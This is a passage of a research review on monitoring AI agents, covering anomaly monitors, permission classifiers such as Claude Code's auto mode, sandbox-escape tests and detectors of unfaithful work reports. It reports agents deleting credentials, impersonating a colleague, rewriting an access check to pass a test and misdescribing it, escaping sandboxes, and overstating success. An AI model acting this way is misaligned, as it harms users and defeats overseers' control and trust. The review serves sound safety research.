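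The checks look far better, but zero false alarms in 63 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.6%. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 63 runs would be (1 − p)⁶³, which falls to 5% when p is 4.6%. The table uses that upper limit as the worst case for the checks on totals.

| Runs that deviate | Share of the monitor's alarms that are real | Same share for the checks, at worst |
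|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 59% |
| 1% | 3% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

Dubey would need about 500 healthy runs without a false alarm to be confident that at least half the alarms are real when 1% of runs deviate. A third check, which tests whether each tool result has a form that the tool can produce, flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, so its false-alarm rate is below about 0.2%. It caught 46% of the runs with corrupted context and 44% of those with loops, but none of the other injected failures.

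Having a language model review the flagged runs can also reduce false alarms. Dubey found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, detected 55% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate. If its errors were independent of the monitor's, sending it only the flagged runs would raise the share of real alarms from 3% to about 25%, but the two together would catch only 30% of deviations. The errors are probably not independent, since the judge caught every case of goal drift but only 18% of the cases of corrupted context, all of which the monitor caught on the same dataset. Requiring both to agree would miss many failures that one of them detects well.

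### Alarms that depend on the clock

Some monitors let old evidence fade with elapsed time instead of with the number of steps. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) shows that such a monitor can be useless at almost any speed at which the agent acts. The monitor scores an agent's "frustration". The score rises with events such as errors, and its distance from a resting level halves every 150 seconds. An alarm sounds at every step where the score is at least 0.7. Modgil replayed 20 coding runs of 25 to 59 actions each, changing only the time between actions.

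| Seconds between actions | Runs that reached the threshold | Median alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 | 16 |
| 15 | 14 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 | 0 |

A simplified version shows the cause. Each error adds 0.15 to a score that halves every 150 seconds and can't exceed 1. If an agent acts once a minute and every action fails, the score settles at 0.15 / (1 − 2^(−60/150)) = 0.62, which is below the threshold of 0.7, so the alarm never sounds. If the agent acts every 1.5 seconds, five errors in ten steps are enough to set it off. Once the score reaches 1, it takes 77 seconds without an error, or about 50 steps, to fall below 0.7.

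A CUSUM that subtracts a fixed amount per step gave alarms at the same steps whatever the timing. It still gave 26 alarms in a typical run, because it too stayed above its threshold. Giving an alarm only when the score first crossed the threshold, and not again until it had fallen below 0.5, reduced the number. With this rule, the frustration monitor gave at most three alarms per run. Dubey's sums also count steps, and the version for release leaves out timing features because they depend on the computer.

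Modgil found the effect through an error in replay software. An earlier paper had reported near-constant alarms and attributed them to frustration that built up faster than it faded. An audit then showed that the software had set the time between actions to zero, so the frustration never faded.

The new paper also needed corrections. Its median time between actions, 1.53 seconds, was measured in a scripted loop with the small model gpt-5.4-mini, not by a logging hook in Claude Code as the first version said. A correlation between the two monitors' critical speeds reflected only how often each run had errors. Modgil withdrew the general claim that real coding agents act fast enough to cause constant alarms. In a companion paper, a production agent with frontier models was slower, and its shorter sessions gave the monitor too little evidence to reach the limit. The replay results still stand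 because they don't depend on any particular agent's speed.

### Failing runs or difficult tasks?

Another approach is to train on failures too. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this for web agents in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, using 2,183 runs by five models. Their monitor counts visible events such as repeated actions, loops and errors. It also prompts the model ten times at each step for its intention, next action and expected result, and measures how much the answers vary.

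One agent had to search for cats in Seattle, but the location field already contained Columbus, Ohio. The agent's typing added text to the old entry instead of replacing it, and the agent kept retyping. Each attempt was reasonable by itself, so a monitor that used the model's token probabilities never raised an alarm. The count of repeated actions triggered an alarm at step 6, ten steps before the test environment ended the run.

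Across the five models, the AUROC with both kinds of feature ranged from 0.65 to 0.85. When Pan and colleagues allowed the monitor to stop 5% of successful runs by mistake, it caught 23–24% of the failures. Allowing 20% raised this to about 44%. They chose the best threshold on the same runs they scored, so results on new runs would probably be a little worse.

The monitor's false alarm rate depended heavily on the training labels. Pan and colleagues labelled a failed run as failing only from its first uncorrected error onwards, and the monitor then stopped 28% of successful runs at a standard threshold. When they labelled the whole run as failing, it stopped around 90%, because it had learned to treat ordinary opening moves as signs of failure. A language model placed most of the labels, and in a sample of 150 runs, 80% of them were within one step of a human's choice.

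In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor using labels that showed only whether each run eventually succeeded. With a target of 10% false alarms, the monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failures on four benchmarks.

Such figures may partly measure how hard the tasks are. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempts two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A monitor that ignores the runs and gives every attempt at the harder task a high score has an AUROC of 0.9 over all 20 runs, but 0.5 within either task, because all ten attempts at a task get the same score.

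In the large collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.9% of the comparisons behind the usual AUROC were between runs of different tasks or by different models. An agent's failure rate on each task was enough by itself to give a score of 0.945. When they compared runs of the same task by the same model, monitors using the first few steps scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Stopping runs early became worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. They also tested Dubey's released monitor and found weak early signals across the published systems. The signal improved later in some runs, reaching 0.65 after 20 turns in one collection.

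This objection applies to PrefixGuard and the web-agent monitor, because both mix tasks when calculating their scores. It applies less to Dubey's tests with injected faults, where the experimenter decides which runs go wrong. A monitor that measures difficulty would help someone looking for overstepping find the kinds of task where agents often have trouble, but not the run in which an agent edited the wrong file.

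### Where faults enter

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the causes of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the main group of 88, the first fault that led to the failure came a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between that fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. A monitor that could recognise the first fault would therefore often have time to act.

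In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the figures were "simulated" and reported the gyms as verified anyway. Some part of the system flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan based on the same false belief.

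These findings favour having a separate reader check the log over measuring surprise. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reader could have detected 74% of the faults, but nobody reran the tasks to test this. They also examined only failures, so it is unknown how many successful runs contain contradictory evidence that turned out not to matter, and such a reader's false alarms can't be estimated without that number.

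Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of its agreement with human annotators. As a partial check, they compared its choices with steps that people had separately marked as decisive, and 59% were within one step. The two labels are defined slightly differently, so some disagreement is expected.

Wang and colleagues also describe a run from another benchmark in which the agent clearly overstepped. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A monitor like Dubey's might well have detected the waiting, but only after the agent had made the unauthorised change to its account.

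### Successful runs that exceed the command

If that agent had found the code and started the server, its run would have counted as a success in most of these experiments, which test for failure, even though it had also renamed the account. An agent that completes its task and does something extra may show none of the usual warning signs, such as loops, errors or hesitation. In the example with two configuration files, the second edit uses the same tool as the first, contains almost the same text and works immediately. A predictor trained on ordinary coding runs would probably show little prediction error on it.

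Some of the results are more relevant to overstepping. On ATBench, a benchmark of safe and unsafe runs, Dubey's monitor caught 51% of the runs in which an agent used more privileges than it should have, compared with 4% of the runs with inaccurate information. This is encouraging, but the benchmark labels whole runs, so the labels don't show whether the monitor reacted to the excessive action or to something else.

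In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tested a monitor on normal plans into which a language model had inserted one to three invalid steps, such as a search for new apps while a customer was asking about roaming charges. One part of the monitor learns which plans go with which tasks, so it makes some use of the command. Another part compresses and reconstructs each plan, using the reconstruction error as a residual. The monitor caught 91% of the altered plans, and its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 5% of normal plans. If 1% of plans had such additions, about one alarm in six would be real.

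However, the inserted steps were meant to be out of place, whereas a competent agent's extra steps are usually related to the task. Advani also reports detection rates of 86% and 92% on two outside collections, but neither contains any normal runs, so a monitor that raised an alarm every time would have scored 100%.

Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence that a successful run can hide a deviation. They separately checked 359 simulated customer-service runs against five shop rules, such as where a refund may go. The agents broke at least one rule in 19 of the 94 failed runs and 21 of the 265 successful ones, so more than half the runs with violations had passed the benchmark. In five of those 21 successful runs, the shop's software had accepted every request.

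If a monitor's training set consists of successful runs like these, about one in every 13 of its examples of healthy behaviour will be a run that broke the rules. Screening the runs against the rules before training would help, but this requires the same written rules that could be used to detect the violations directly.

None of these experiments was a direct test, which would use many successful runs of the same task by the same agent, some within the user's instructions and some beyond them, and measure how well the monitor separates the two groups.

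## Experiments on agents that exceed harmless instructions

Qu and colleagues built a benchmark, OverEager-Bench, in which an agent can complete its task and still fail because of what else it did. In one scenario, a user casually asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, .env.old, holds the only copy of the production database's address and an access key. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five files when running the model Sonnet 4.6. Three of the four agent products tested destroyed the credentials.

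In symbols, with A as the set of actions that the prompt authorises, an action op is overeager if

op ∉ A and (W(op) ≠ ∅ or R(op) ∩ S ≠ ∅)

where W(op) is whatever the action changes, R(op) is whatever it reads, and S is a list of sensitive places such as stored keys and the command history. Deleting .env.old qualifies because it is outside A and changes something. Reading an ordinary project file doesn't, and neither does announcing a deletion without carrying it out.

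No program can read A off a prompt, so Qu and colleagues wrote "traps" for each scenario, such as a check for whether .env.old is gone. A run counts as overeager if at least one trap fires. The benchmark has 500 scenarios, and about 7,500 runs cover 15 combinations of product and model. The table gives the share of overeager runs for the three models that all four products used:

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
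|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The same model overstepped far more often in some products than in others. Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rates to its policy of asking before it continues. However, they had turned off confirmation prompts in OpenHands too, so no user could refuse an action. The agent may have stopped on its own more often, or the recorder for OpenHands may have missed some actions. OpenHands completed slightly more tasks than the other products, so its low rates weren't simply a result of doing less work.

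Some of the overeager runs would have looked like successes to most monitors. One agent, asked to deploy a service to a staging server, searched the command history for an old database password, used it, and deployed the service. In another run, a test was failing with the message "unauthorized", and the user wanted it to pass. Claude Code rewrote the access check to let everyone in, with only a comment where the check should have been. Its closing message misleadingly described the new code as running "after the auth check".

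### When the request states its limits

Qu and colleagues also prepared two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a paragraph listing what the user consented to. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 overstepped in none of the 76 runs with that paragraph and in 13 (17.1%) without it. Removing the paragraph raised the rate from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. Qu and colleagues conclude that a benchmark whose prompts spell out the limits tests whether an agent can match its actions to a list, not whether it can infer the limits itself.

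The effect was much smaller in the main benchmark, where the wording, files and traps also varied. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of the runs with no stated limits and in 11.8% of the runs that named what was out of scope, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 76 paired scenarios were hand-picked, and one of their rates fell from 21.1% to 6.6% when the test was repeated with a different random seed. Written limits help in some tasks, but they don't reliably stop an agent from overstepping. In one run, OpenHands deleted a folder containing a file marked "do not delete", although the prompt had stated what was off limits.

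To detect overstepping, a monitor needs A, the set of permitted actions, just as the tank's monitor needed the operators' own setpoint. If the prompt lists the permitted actions, the monitor can take A from the prompt. If the prompt is just "tidy up this folder", a perfect operating-system log may show five deletions, but the monitor can't tell from the log and the request that three of them were wrong.

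### Requests that don't name the target

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents do with vague instructions. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 kinds of task from software operations, such as deleting an old branch or rolling back a release, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool. Each task has 32 wordings, which vary in how clearly they state the intended action (four levels), how precisely they identify the object (four levels), and whether the action would affect a contained or a shared system (two levels), giving 2,208 prompts in total. Within each task, the files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same, so any difference in behaviour came from the wording.

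The agents worked in isolated containers with confirmation prompts turned off. A program compared the state before and after each run with a list of what the agent should change and what it had to leave alone.

| Agent and model | Acted | Acted correctly | Overstepped | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
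| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

Overstepping here means acting on the wrong object or more broadly than necessary. Agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. DeepSeek-v4 had the most correct runs and the most violations, because it almost never stopped to ask.

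The next table shows how the wording affected the share of actions that were correct, for all five combinations together:

| What the wording varied | Clearest, or contained | Vaguest, or shared |
|---|---|---|
| Which object to act on | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| What to do | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| How far the effects reach | 42.4% | 43.0% |

The 8.6% partly results from the experiment's design. At the vaguest level, a phrase such as "the old one" fits several objects but the scoring accepts only one, so an agent that acts will usually be wrong. How often the agents held back is a better measure at that level, and they still acted in about 60% of runs. They were also almost as likely to act when a mistake would reach a shared or production system (64.0%) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

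Agents asked more questions as the object became less clear, but not as the possible damage grew. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent has an obvious question to ask when the object is missing, such as which of three branches the user means, but has no missing fact to ask about when the risk is larger. The software around the model also affected how often it asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, possibly because Codex has a dedicated tool for asking.

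### Who decides what the user authorised

Users are best placed to judge whether an action exceeds their instructions, but they may not check. They approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a dangerous command would have harmed them less than it would a real developer, but the decline over a session suggests that the number of prompts was part of the problem.

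The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts. They make one decision about the whole task while they are still thinking about what they want. This suggests that an agent should agree with the user at the start on what it will act on and within what limits, and interrupt later only for steps that it can't undo or that go beyond the agreed plan. The monitor could also compare the agent's actions with the approved plan, which would be more precise than the original request. For example, if the plan named only the test server's file, an edit to the production server's file would clearly deviate from it.

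Written rules give the same verdict every time, but they can be wrong. Qu and colleagues had two people check 50 runs, 25 of which the traps had flagged. The reviewers agreed with 19 of the 25 flags and found no violations the traps had missed. All six false alarms came from one category, in which a trap could fire because the record of files after the run was empty. In a repeat of the benchmark, that category accounted for about 18% of Claude Code's flagged runs and 22% of Codex CLI's, so some of the published rates are probably too high.

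The two annotators agreed with each other on 88% of the runs. They had marked 30% and 38% of the runs as overeager, and labels handed out at random in those proportions would agree about 55% of the time. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining gap that the annotators closed:

(0.88 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.73

This is usually considered good agreement, but the annotators could see the traps' results before judging each run, which probably made their answers more similar. They still disagreed on 6 of the 50 runs. A detector that matched one annotator perfectly would therefore be wrong on 12% of the runs by the other's labels, so an error rate of a few per cent on data like this means little.

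A second model can also act as the judge. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on finished runs with an average of 24 steps. The faults in these runs included unauthorised actions, such as booking a hotel when the user had asked only for a comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 at telling risky runs from safe ones, but only 36 when it also had to find the risky step and name the exact type of fault. The benchmark kept only runs that all three human reviewers accepted (their agreement had a kappa of 0.54), so it lacks the disputed cases that a monitor would meet in practice.

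### How well permission classifiers work

Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a second model to approve or block the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because these might persuade it to approve a call. The classifier treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user authorises it. A quick first pass blocks any doubtful call, and a slower pass that reasons in writing reviews only the blocked calls.

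On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the full system blocked 0.4%. On 52 real overeager actions, the first pass missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the full system's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted something that looked like permission. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as consent to a forced push that overwrites the shared history. It had both the log and the request, but was wrong about what the user had authorised.

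At these rates, about 17% of blocked calls will be overeager if one tool call in a thousand is overeager, and about 68% if one in a hundred is. An agent that makes 100 harmless calls has about a one in three chance of at least one wrong block, assuming the errors are independent. A wrong block usually does little harm because the agent is told why the call was blocked and tries another way.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on a harder benchmark, AmPermBench, whose 128 prompts make the user's aim clear but do not fully specify the action's target, scope or risk. The agents took 253 state-changing actions.

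| Test | Overeager or dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' real sessions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
| AmPermBench, all 253 actions | 81.0% | Not reported |
| AmPermBench, the 160 actions the classifier saw | 70.3% | 31.9% |

As the last row shows, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the actions that went too far and 31.9% of those that didn't, so its decisions on these ambiguous requests were essentially unrelated to whether an action was authorised. Anthropic's figures differ, but both sets could be right, because a clearly dangerous planted command is much easier to judge than a deletion the user may or may not have meant. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since this April 2026 test.

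The other 93 actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check. When the usual clean-up command was missing, agents often edited the underlying files instead, and auto mode missed 92.9% of the excessive actions in that group of tasks. In the example with two configuration files, auto mode would also allow the unwanted edit if both files were in the same project.

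### Judging effects instead of commands

A classifier that reads only the command can't determine what a script will do. The command "make clean" might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that tests a command by running it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command with the network disconnected, and gives a second model a short report of what changed, what the command read and where it tried to connect. If the second model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

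They tested it on 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark and on 102 tasks in which a tool that looks harmless secretly destroys a file. Each of these 102 tasks is paired with one that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Approval system | SABER tasks harmed | Hidden-harm tasks harmed | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
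| Caper's model without the report of effects | – | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the model could prevent harm only by also blocking most of the harmless twins. Part of Caper's advantage over auto mode comes from the different software around the agent. When Caper ran inside Claude Code, harm still occurred in 10.0% of the SABER tasks. Auto mode's classifier also ran on an OpenAI model in this comparison, instead of Anthropic's.

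Who reviews an agent's changes affects how much harm remains. Wu and colleagues also tested a system that shows the agent a summary of its own changes after each command and leaves it to undo them. With that system, harm remained in 35.3% of the hidden-harm tasks, over four times the rate with Caper.

These results are better evidence about concealed damage than about overstepping. In SABER, 275 tasks contain instructions planted for the agent, and only 174 concern an agent's own mistakes on a reasonable request. When a deployment tool replaces the source code with a comment, the model can easily judge that effect once it sees it, because nobody wants that result. But if a user asks an agent to delete "the old branch" and there are three, seeing which branch it deleted doesn't reveal which one the user meant. Caper also checks only shell commands, so it would miss a direct edit to the production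 server's configuration file.

### The laboratories' tests of November 2026

*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely than earlier models to escape from a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach) in controlled tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

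*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which an agent gets a routine task and a weak sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misused what they found far less often than earlier models did. Changes to the set-up reduced reaching outside by up to 96%. One change was to describe the sandbox and its rules to the model, which gives it written limits that an ordinary request lacks.

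OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Such an omission is easier to detect than an unauthorised edit, because the log contains the failed attempt and a reviewer only has to compare it with the agent's report.

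All these scenarios are artificial, and models increasingly recognize this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, signs inside the network linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema argues that Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed those choices.

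If a model is more careful when it suspects it is being tested, the fall from 39% to 3.1% may overstate the improvement in real work. Santos-Grueiro's limit on the difference between tests and real use, √(2I), can't rule this out. For a model that always recognises a test, I can be as high as ln 2 (0.69 nats), so the limit can exceed 100 percentage points.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation could also be less careful, because its actions seem to have no real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four security tests in which Claude models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The tests would have to be repeated with a different description of the environment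 to show how much the models' belief that they were in a simulation contributed.

Simulated tasks can still show that an agent is capable of a certain kind of overstepping, and whether a monitor catches it. Comparisons within one benchmark are also fairly reliable if the model is equally likely to treat the task as a test in both conditions, which is probably true when only a branch name changes. They are less reliable when the change itself suggests a test, as a paragraph headed "Scope of consent" may well do for a model that has seen many tests.

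## Agents in real use: session records and incidents

When developers use agents for ordinary work, there is no evaluation for the model to recognise. But nobody has listed beforehand what each user authorised, so researchers have to infer deviations from the session records or the user's reactions.

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. Each session includes the conversation and the tool calls, so researchers can check an agent's self-report against its actions.

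### How much of the log a report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 SWE-chat sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. They reduced each agent's plan, log and closing report to a sequence of action types: read, write, execute, network, orchestrate (managing task lists and sub-agents) and other. A program classified the tool calls, and a language model picked out the steps in the plans and the claims in the reports.

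Let P, L and R be the sequences for the plan, the log and the report, and |P| the number of steps in P. LCS(P, L) is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both P and L in the same order, ignoring any steps in between. The three measures are

Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Omission = 1 − (actions in L that match a claim in the report) / |L|

Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

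Divergence is zero if the agent carried out every planned step in order. Repair is positive if the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log.

Suppose a coding agent plans to read the test server's configuration file, change the timeout and run the tests. It reads and changes that file, but it also changes the production server's file and never runs the tests. It then reports that it updated the test server's file and ran the tests.

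| Record | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute |
| Log | read, write, write |
| Report | write, execute |

Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. Only one of the three logged actions matches a claim, so omission is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. Both steps in the report appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so repair is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5.

In the real sessions, omission averaged 0.906, so reports referred to about one action in eleven. A high value is expected even when the agent chooses well what to mention, because each claim can match at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and four claims in its report, and a session of that size has an omission of at least 1 − 4/59 = 0.93.

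Omission also gives every action the same weight. In the example, the score would still be 0.67 if the report had mentioned only the production edit or only the reading. Someone looking for unauthorised actions needs to know which actions are missing from the report, and the score doesn't show that.

Neither omission nor divergence would be a good way to detect code that needs correcting. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Divergence, in which the agent departs from its stated plan, had no measurable relationship with later changes.

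### Reports that drift towards the plan

Median repair was zero, but repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55 over 2,327 sessions). This relationship hardly changed when Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences. They conclude that reports follow the log when an agent keeps to its plan, and shift back towards the plan when it doesn't.

But part of this relationship follows from the definitions. If every planned step appears in the log in order, the report shares at least as much with the log as with the plan, so repair can't be positive. More generally, repair is at most divergence × |P| / |R|. This limit rises with divergence even if agents always write their reports the same way.

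A higher ceiling doesn't by itself raise the scores, and in the most divergent sessions the whole distribution had moved upwards. The drift is therefore probably real, but the correlation overstates its strength. As Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out, the drift also isn't evidence of an intent to mislead. A model summarising a long session might simply use the plan as a convenient outline.

### A validation step that failed

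Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also checked how many claims the log supported. A program could settle claims that named a file or a command. A language model judged most of the rest, which were just over half of the total. To test the model, they hand-coded 99 of the claims it had judged, without seeing its verdicts.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
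| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the human coder agreed on 55 of the 99 claims. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.185, compared with 0.73 for Qu and colleagues' two annotators. In 37 of the 44 errors, the model accepted a claim that the human coder rejected, and in the other seven it rejected a claim that the coder accepted.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the model's overall figure of 35.3% of claims unsupported by the log. They still rely on the omission score, because a judge's leniency can only increase the number of actions matched to claims, which makes omission look smaller.

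The rejected claims include "All tests pass" in a session where the agent had only searched the text of the test files, and a statement that the agent had pushed its changes to the shared repository when the log contained no push. False claims like these are a different fault from omissions, such as leaving out the production edit, and a report can have either fault without the other. A monitor has to check each action in the log against the report to find omissions, and each claim in the report against the log to find false claims.

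### False and unsupported claims

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one report from each where possible, which left 435 usable reports. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another checked the result. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they established. Fifty-seven reports contained three or more such claims.

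Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims to find out what kinds go wrong. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted the problem.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its work to the wrong branch |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
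| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent presented a guess about silent audio as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check was for the previous version |

Some claims belong to more than one category. The shares cover only mistakes that a user noticed, and the mix may be different among unnoticed mistakes.

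Most of these claims involved real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed the result. But it pushed to a branch in the main repository, while the pull request was tracking the contributor's own copy, so the task was unfinished. A monitor that checked only whether a push had taken place would have approved the report. To catch the mistake, it would also have needed the user's request.

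### A detector for unfaithful reports

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to automate the comparison. It gives a language model, GPT-6 Astra, the complete report and the records that precede it. Using the categories above as a guide, the model picks out each claim it can check, compares it with the records, and returns a verdict with evidence. The model doesn't see the user's later reaction, which might reveal the answer.

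They compared this with a baseline in which the same model received the same material but only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims detected | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two rows. Macro-F1 is the average of that score and the corresponding score for faithful claims, so for FaithDetector it is (88.91 + 97.21) / 2 = 93.06. The improvement of about 13 points shows that telling a model what to look for helps a good deal.

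Most claims are faithful, and faithful claims are easier to classify, which raises the macro-F1. The published rates imply that about 480 claims were unfaithful and that FaithDetector missed about 60 of them and wrongly flagged about 40 faithful ones. If the errors are independent, a report with six faithful claims would have about a one in eight chance of at least one false alarm.

FaithDetector raises some false alarms because it requires too much evidence. In one session, an agent reported that installing a software package had created a file. The installation had succeeded and normally creates that file, so the annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never checked that the file was there. Yang and colleagues caution that their annotations may share some of the detector's errors, which would make the detector's score too high.

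FaithDetector would catch the invented test run in the example with two configuration files, but it would miss the production edit because it checks only the claims in the report, and that edit isn't mentioned there. A second check could list every change missing from the report, and this list would usually be much shorter than the full log.

### What developers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. It counted a problem only if the developer objected to something or corrected the agent in the conversation. A language model found 16,118 such episodes. Two people checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% of them genuine.

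| What the developer objected to | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| It misread the request | 27.0% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| It misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% |
| It went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| It made an error in running a command or tool | 2.9% |

An episode can appear in several rows. The unwanted production edit would count as going beyond the request, or as a broken instruction if the user had said to leave production alone. The 10.2% figure therefore leaves out some cases where an agent did too much. Agents that went beyond the request often treated a question about the code as permission to change it, or turned a small task into a larger redesign.

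In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust. In another 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, and in 11 episodes (0.07%) the damage was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent had crossed an explicit limit, for example by rewriting a project's version history and deleting work that the developer had not yet saved to it. These percentages are approximate because the model's severity ratings matched the human labels only 64% of the time.

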